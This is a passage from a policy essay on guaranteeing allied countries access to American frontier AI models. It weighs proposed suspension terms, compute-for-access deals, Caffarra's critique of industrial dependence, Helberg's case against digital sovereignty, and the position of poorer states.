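Guaranteeing access without exceptions would be reckless, because the United States has to be able to stop a dangerous model that its allies are using, but a vague exception would make the guarantee worthless. World trade law has a vague exception for whatever a country "considers necessary" to protect its essential security, and American governments maintain that no court can second-guess their use of it. When trade panels ruled against American steel tariffs in December 2022, the United States rejected the rulings and kept the tariffs.

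A better precedent comes from the oil trade. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement, which applied from 1994 to 2020, Canada could restrict energy exports to the United States in a shortage only if American buyers kept their recent share of the total supply. Canadians would have had to share the cut. Under a similar rule for AI, a government that cut off other countries would also have to reduce access at home.

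An agreement along these lines would need at least the following terms:

1. Customers in the protected country get each commercial model on the same day and terms as American customers.
2. The United States may suspend access only for a defined incident or a demonstrated weakness that could cause serious harm, and never because of a dispute over trade or foreign policy.
3. A suspension covers American customers too, unless the evidence points to particular users.
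4. The protected country's AI safety institute sees the evidence within 24 hours.
5. The suspension lapses after a week unless a panel with members from both countries extends it.
6. An older model stays available where that is safe, and access returns to both countries at the same time.

The June order shows what these terms would change. The letter would have broken the third term because it barred only foreigners, although the worldwide outage would have complied with that term. Returning Mythos 5 to American organisations first would have broken the sixth.

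The guarantee would also have to bind the US government, because a Commerce Department order overrides a contract with Anthropic. Congress could write the terms into export control law, which would at least give a court a rule to apply. Microsoft's April 2025 pledge shows how far a company can go alone. According to CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash*, Microsoft promised to keep backup data in Switzerland, to provide access to the relevant data and code, and to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe.

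Backing up a frontier model is riskier than backing up a hospital's records. A copy of the weights in Zurich, ready to run if the US government cut off the original, would give thieves a second target, and a dangerous model might keep running after its developer had tried to stop it. An older, well-tested model would be safer to store, and it would be good enough for most hospitals for several months.

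### Leicht, Caffarra and the strength of middle powers

Washington has little reason to sign such an agreement unless it gets something in return. Leicht believes middle powers could offer computing capacity. American developers are short of compute for inference, and data centres in the United States face local opposition. A country that could get a gigawatt of capacity running within one to two years could ask for the same commercial models that Americans get, an exchange Leicht calls compute-for-access.

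Leicht would make the deal with the developers rather than the US government. A deal with the government can get drawn into unrelated disputes, as Britain found when the United States brought food standards into their technology negotiations. A developer with several gigawatts of data centre capacity abroad would also have its own reason to lobby Washington against restrictions. For the most sensitive models, Leicht thinks compute would matter less than shared security standards, which would inevitably cover an organisation's ties to China.

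In his later essay "Alliance Engine", Leicht adds industrial AI to the offer. European industry has data and expertise that American developers want, so the two sides could build it together and share the gains. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) regards this as a trap. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, she argues that it would move Europe's dependence from the cloud into the factory. The model would take in a manufacturer's processes, trade secrets, prices and correspondence on an American company's computers.

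In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, written in November, Caffarra (2026) makes the economic argument that profits go to whoever has more bargaining power, which depends on having an alternative. She writes that a factory built around one model no longer has an alternative, and that no contract would protect it in the long run because circumstances change. She compares such factories with the earlier generation of European businesses that relied on American search engines and app stores and expected fair terms. She wants Europe to build its own stack.

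The two kinds of asset shift bargaining power in opposite directions, which helps to explain the disagreement. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described how a host country gains power over a foreign mining company once the mine is built, because the company can't take it home. The same applies to a data centre, so Leicht's hosts would have more bargaining power after construction than before, at least until the chips were out of date. Integrating a factory with a model strengthens the model's supplier instead, because the factory can't easily switch to another supplier, while the supplier has many other customers. Caffarra's objection is therefore more convincing against Leicht's second proposal than against his first.

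The first has another weakness. Leicht gave his interview while the two Anthropic models were offline, and he called the episode a red herring because no market had access. He thought a ban that spared American customers was unlikely to rest on serious security concerns. Yet officials had cited national security for an order that, on paper, spared American customers. A developer with a data centre in Norway would have had a reason to protest on Norway's behalf, but it would have had to comply with the order first.

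Caffarra's remedy also depends on an alternative that Europe doesn't fully control. She points out that European companies are adopting open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones. A manufacturer that could switch to one in a month would get better terms from an American supplier even if it never switched. But it would be relying on Chinese developers to keep publishing good models, and they could stop at any time.

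A third position is that middle powers have leverage but have used it one country at a time. Chatham House describes specialisation as one route, in which a country makes itself indispensable at a single step of the supply chain. The Netherlands has done this through ASML. *The Future's Not Set*, guywj's reply to Leicht, argues that ASML's monopoly gave the Dutch almost no influence and exposed them to more American pressure, because the United States can retaliate through security, finance and trade.

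The reply proposes a negotiating bloc that would pool its members' leverage, including Dutch chipmaking machines, South Korean memory, Japanese equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy. Washington could still pressure the members one by one, but it could do the same to the participants in Leicht's $500 billion project. A failed bloc would also cost very little, so it is the sensible thing to try first. To be credible, the bloc would have to agree beforehand how to compensate any member Washington punished.

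### The State Department's case against digital sovereignty

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary who designed Pax Silica, thinks countries should not want this kind of independence. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, he imagines forty governments that each pledge a national cloud and a national model. They would spend billions copying one another in markets too small to support any of them, and American companies would have moved on by the time they finished. He thinks countries should instead contribute what they do best, such as minerals, talent or capital, and buy the rest from partners they trust. Pax Silica is meant to be such a "coalition of capabilities".

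The economic part of this argument is strong. Forty frontier models would be a waste, and Leicht's estimate suggests that few countries could afford even one. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Leicht and Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, also argue for concentrating on use, because middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. But a country that succeeds at this will depend more on the models than one that fails, so it will need guaranteed access more.

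Helberg's main example is 5G, the mobile network standard. The United States had no large maker of network equipment, so American companies bought from trusted allies and built profitable software that ran on those networks. But the example also supports the other side, because the United States did not buy from the cheapest large supplier, China's Huawei, for fear of what Beijing could do with control of American networks. It accepted dependence on Sweden and Finland, which have little ability to coerce it. Europeans who worry about an American cut-off are applying the same reasoning to a much more powerful supplier.

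### States with neither chips nor leverage

Helberg's essay is aimed mainly at the United Nations, which wants every country to have an "irreducible minimum" of its own computers, data and models. The UN secretariat has proposed a multibillion-dollar fund to help pay for this. For a country like Malawi or Laos, which has no company like ASML and could not build a gigawatt data centre in two years, the fund may be the only offer that doesn't require anything in return.

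Guaranteed access would help such countries least, because they have nothing to trade for a guarantee and a list of trusted partners would probably leave them out. They could still benefit if a guarantee let any country that met the security standards join on the same terms, and if they had help paying to meet those standards.

They may find it easier to buy from the US. A US government programme will support consortia that export complete packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, reports that the programme had attracted 78 applications by July and that the chosen consortia can get financing and preferential export licences. A buyer would have a data centre in its capital and perhaps a cheap loan, but the US government could still exert control over the supplier of every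 layer.

Independent capacity elsewhere helps poorer countries indirectly. If Europe, Canada or Japan sold a competitive model, a hospital in Malawi could choose among suppliers that answered to different governments. Open-weight models help more directly, because people can run a small one on an ordinary computer without anyone's permission. But poorer countries also have the fewest specialists to deal with an attack by a copy of a model that someone else is running, so they bear a disproportionate share of the risk from models nobody can recall.

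Joint institutions could give poor countries the most, depending on how votes and services are allocated. In the Multi-Sovereign plan, quotas based on population would favour Nigeria over Norway, and if each state had one vote, a group of poor countries could reach the 30% needed to stop the organisation. The United States and China would have to accept both rules, which is hard to imagine. Intelsat gave small members little power because votes depended on investment, but it charged them the same rate for telephone service as the richest members.
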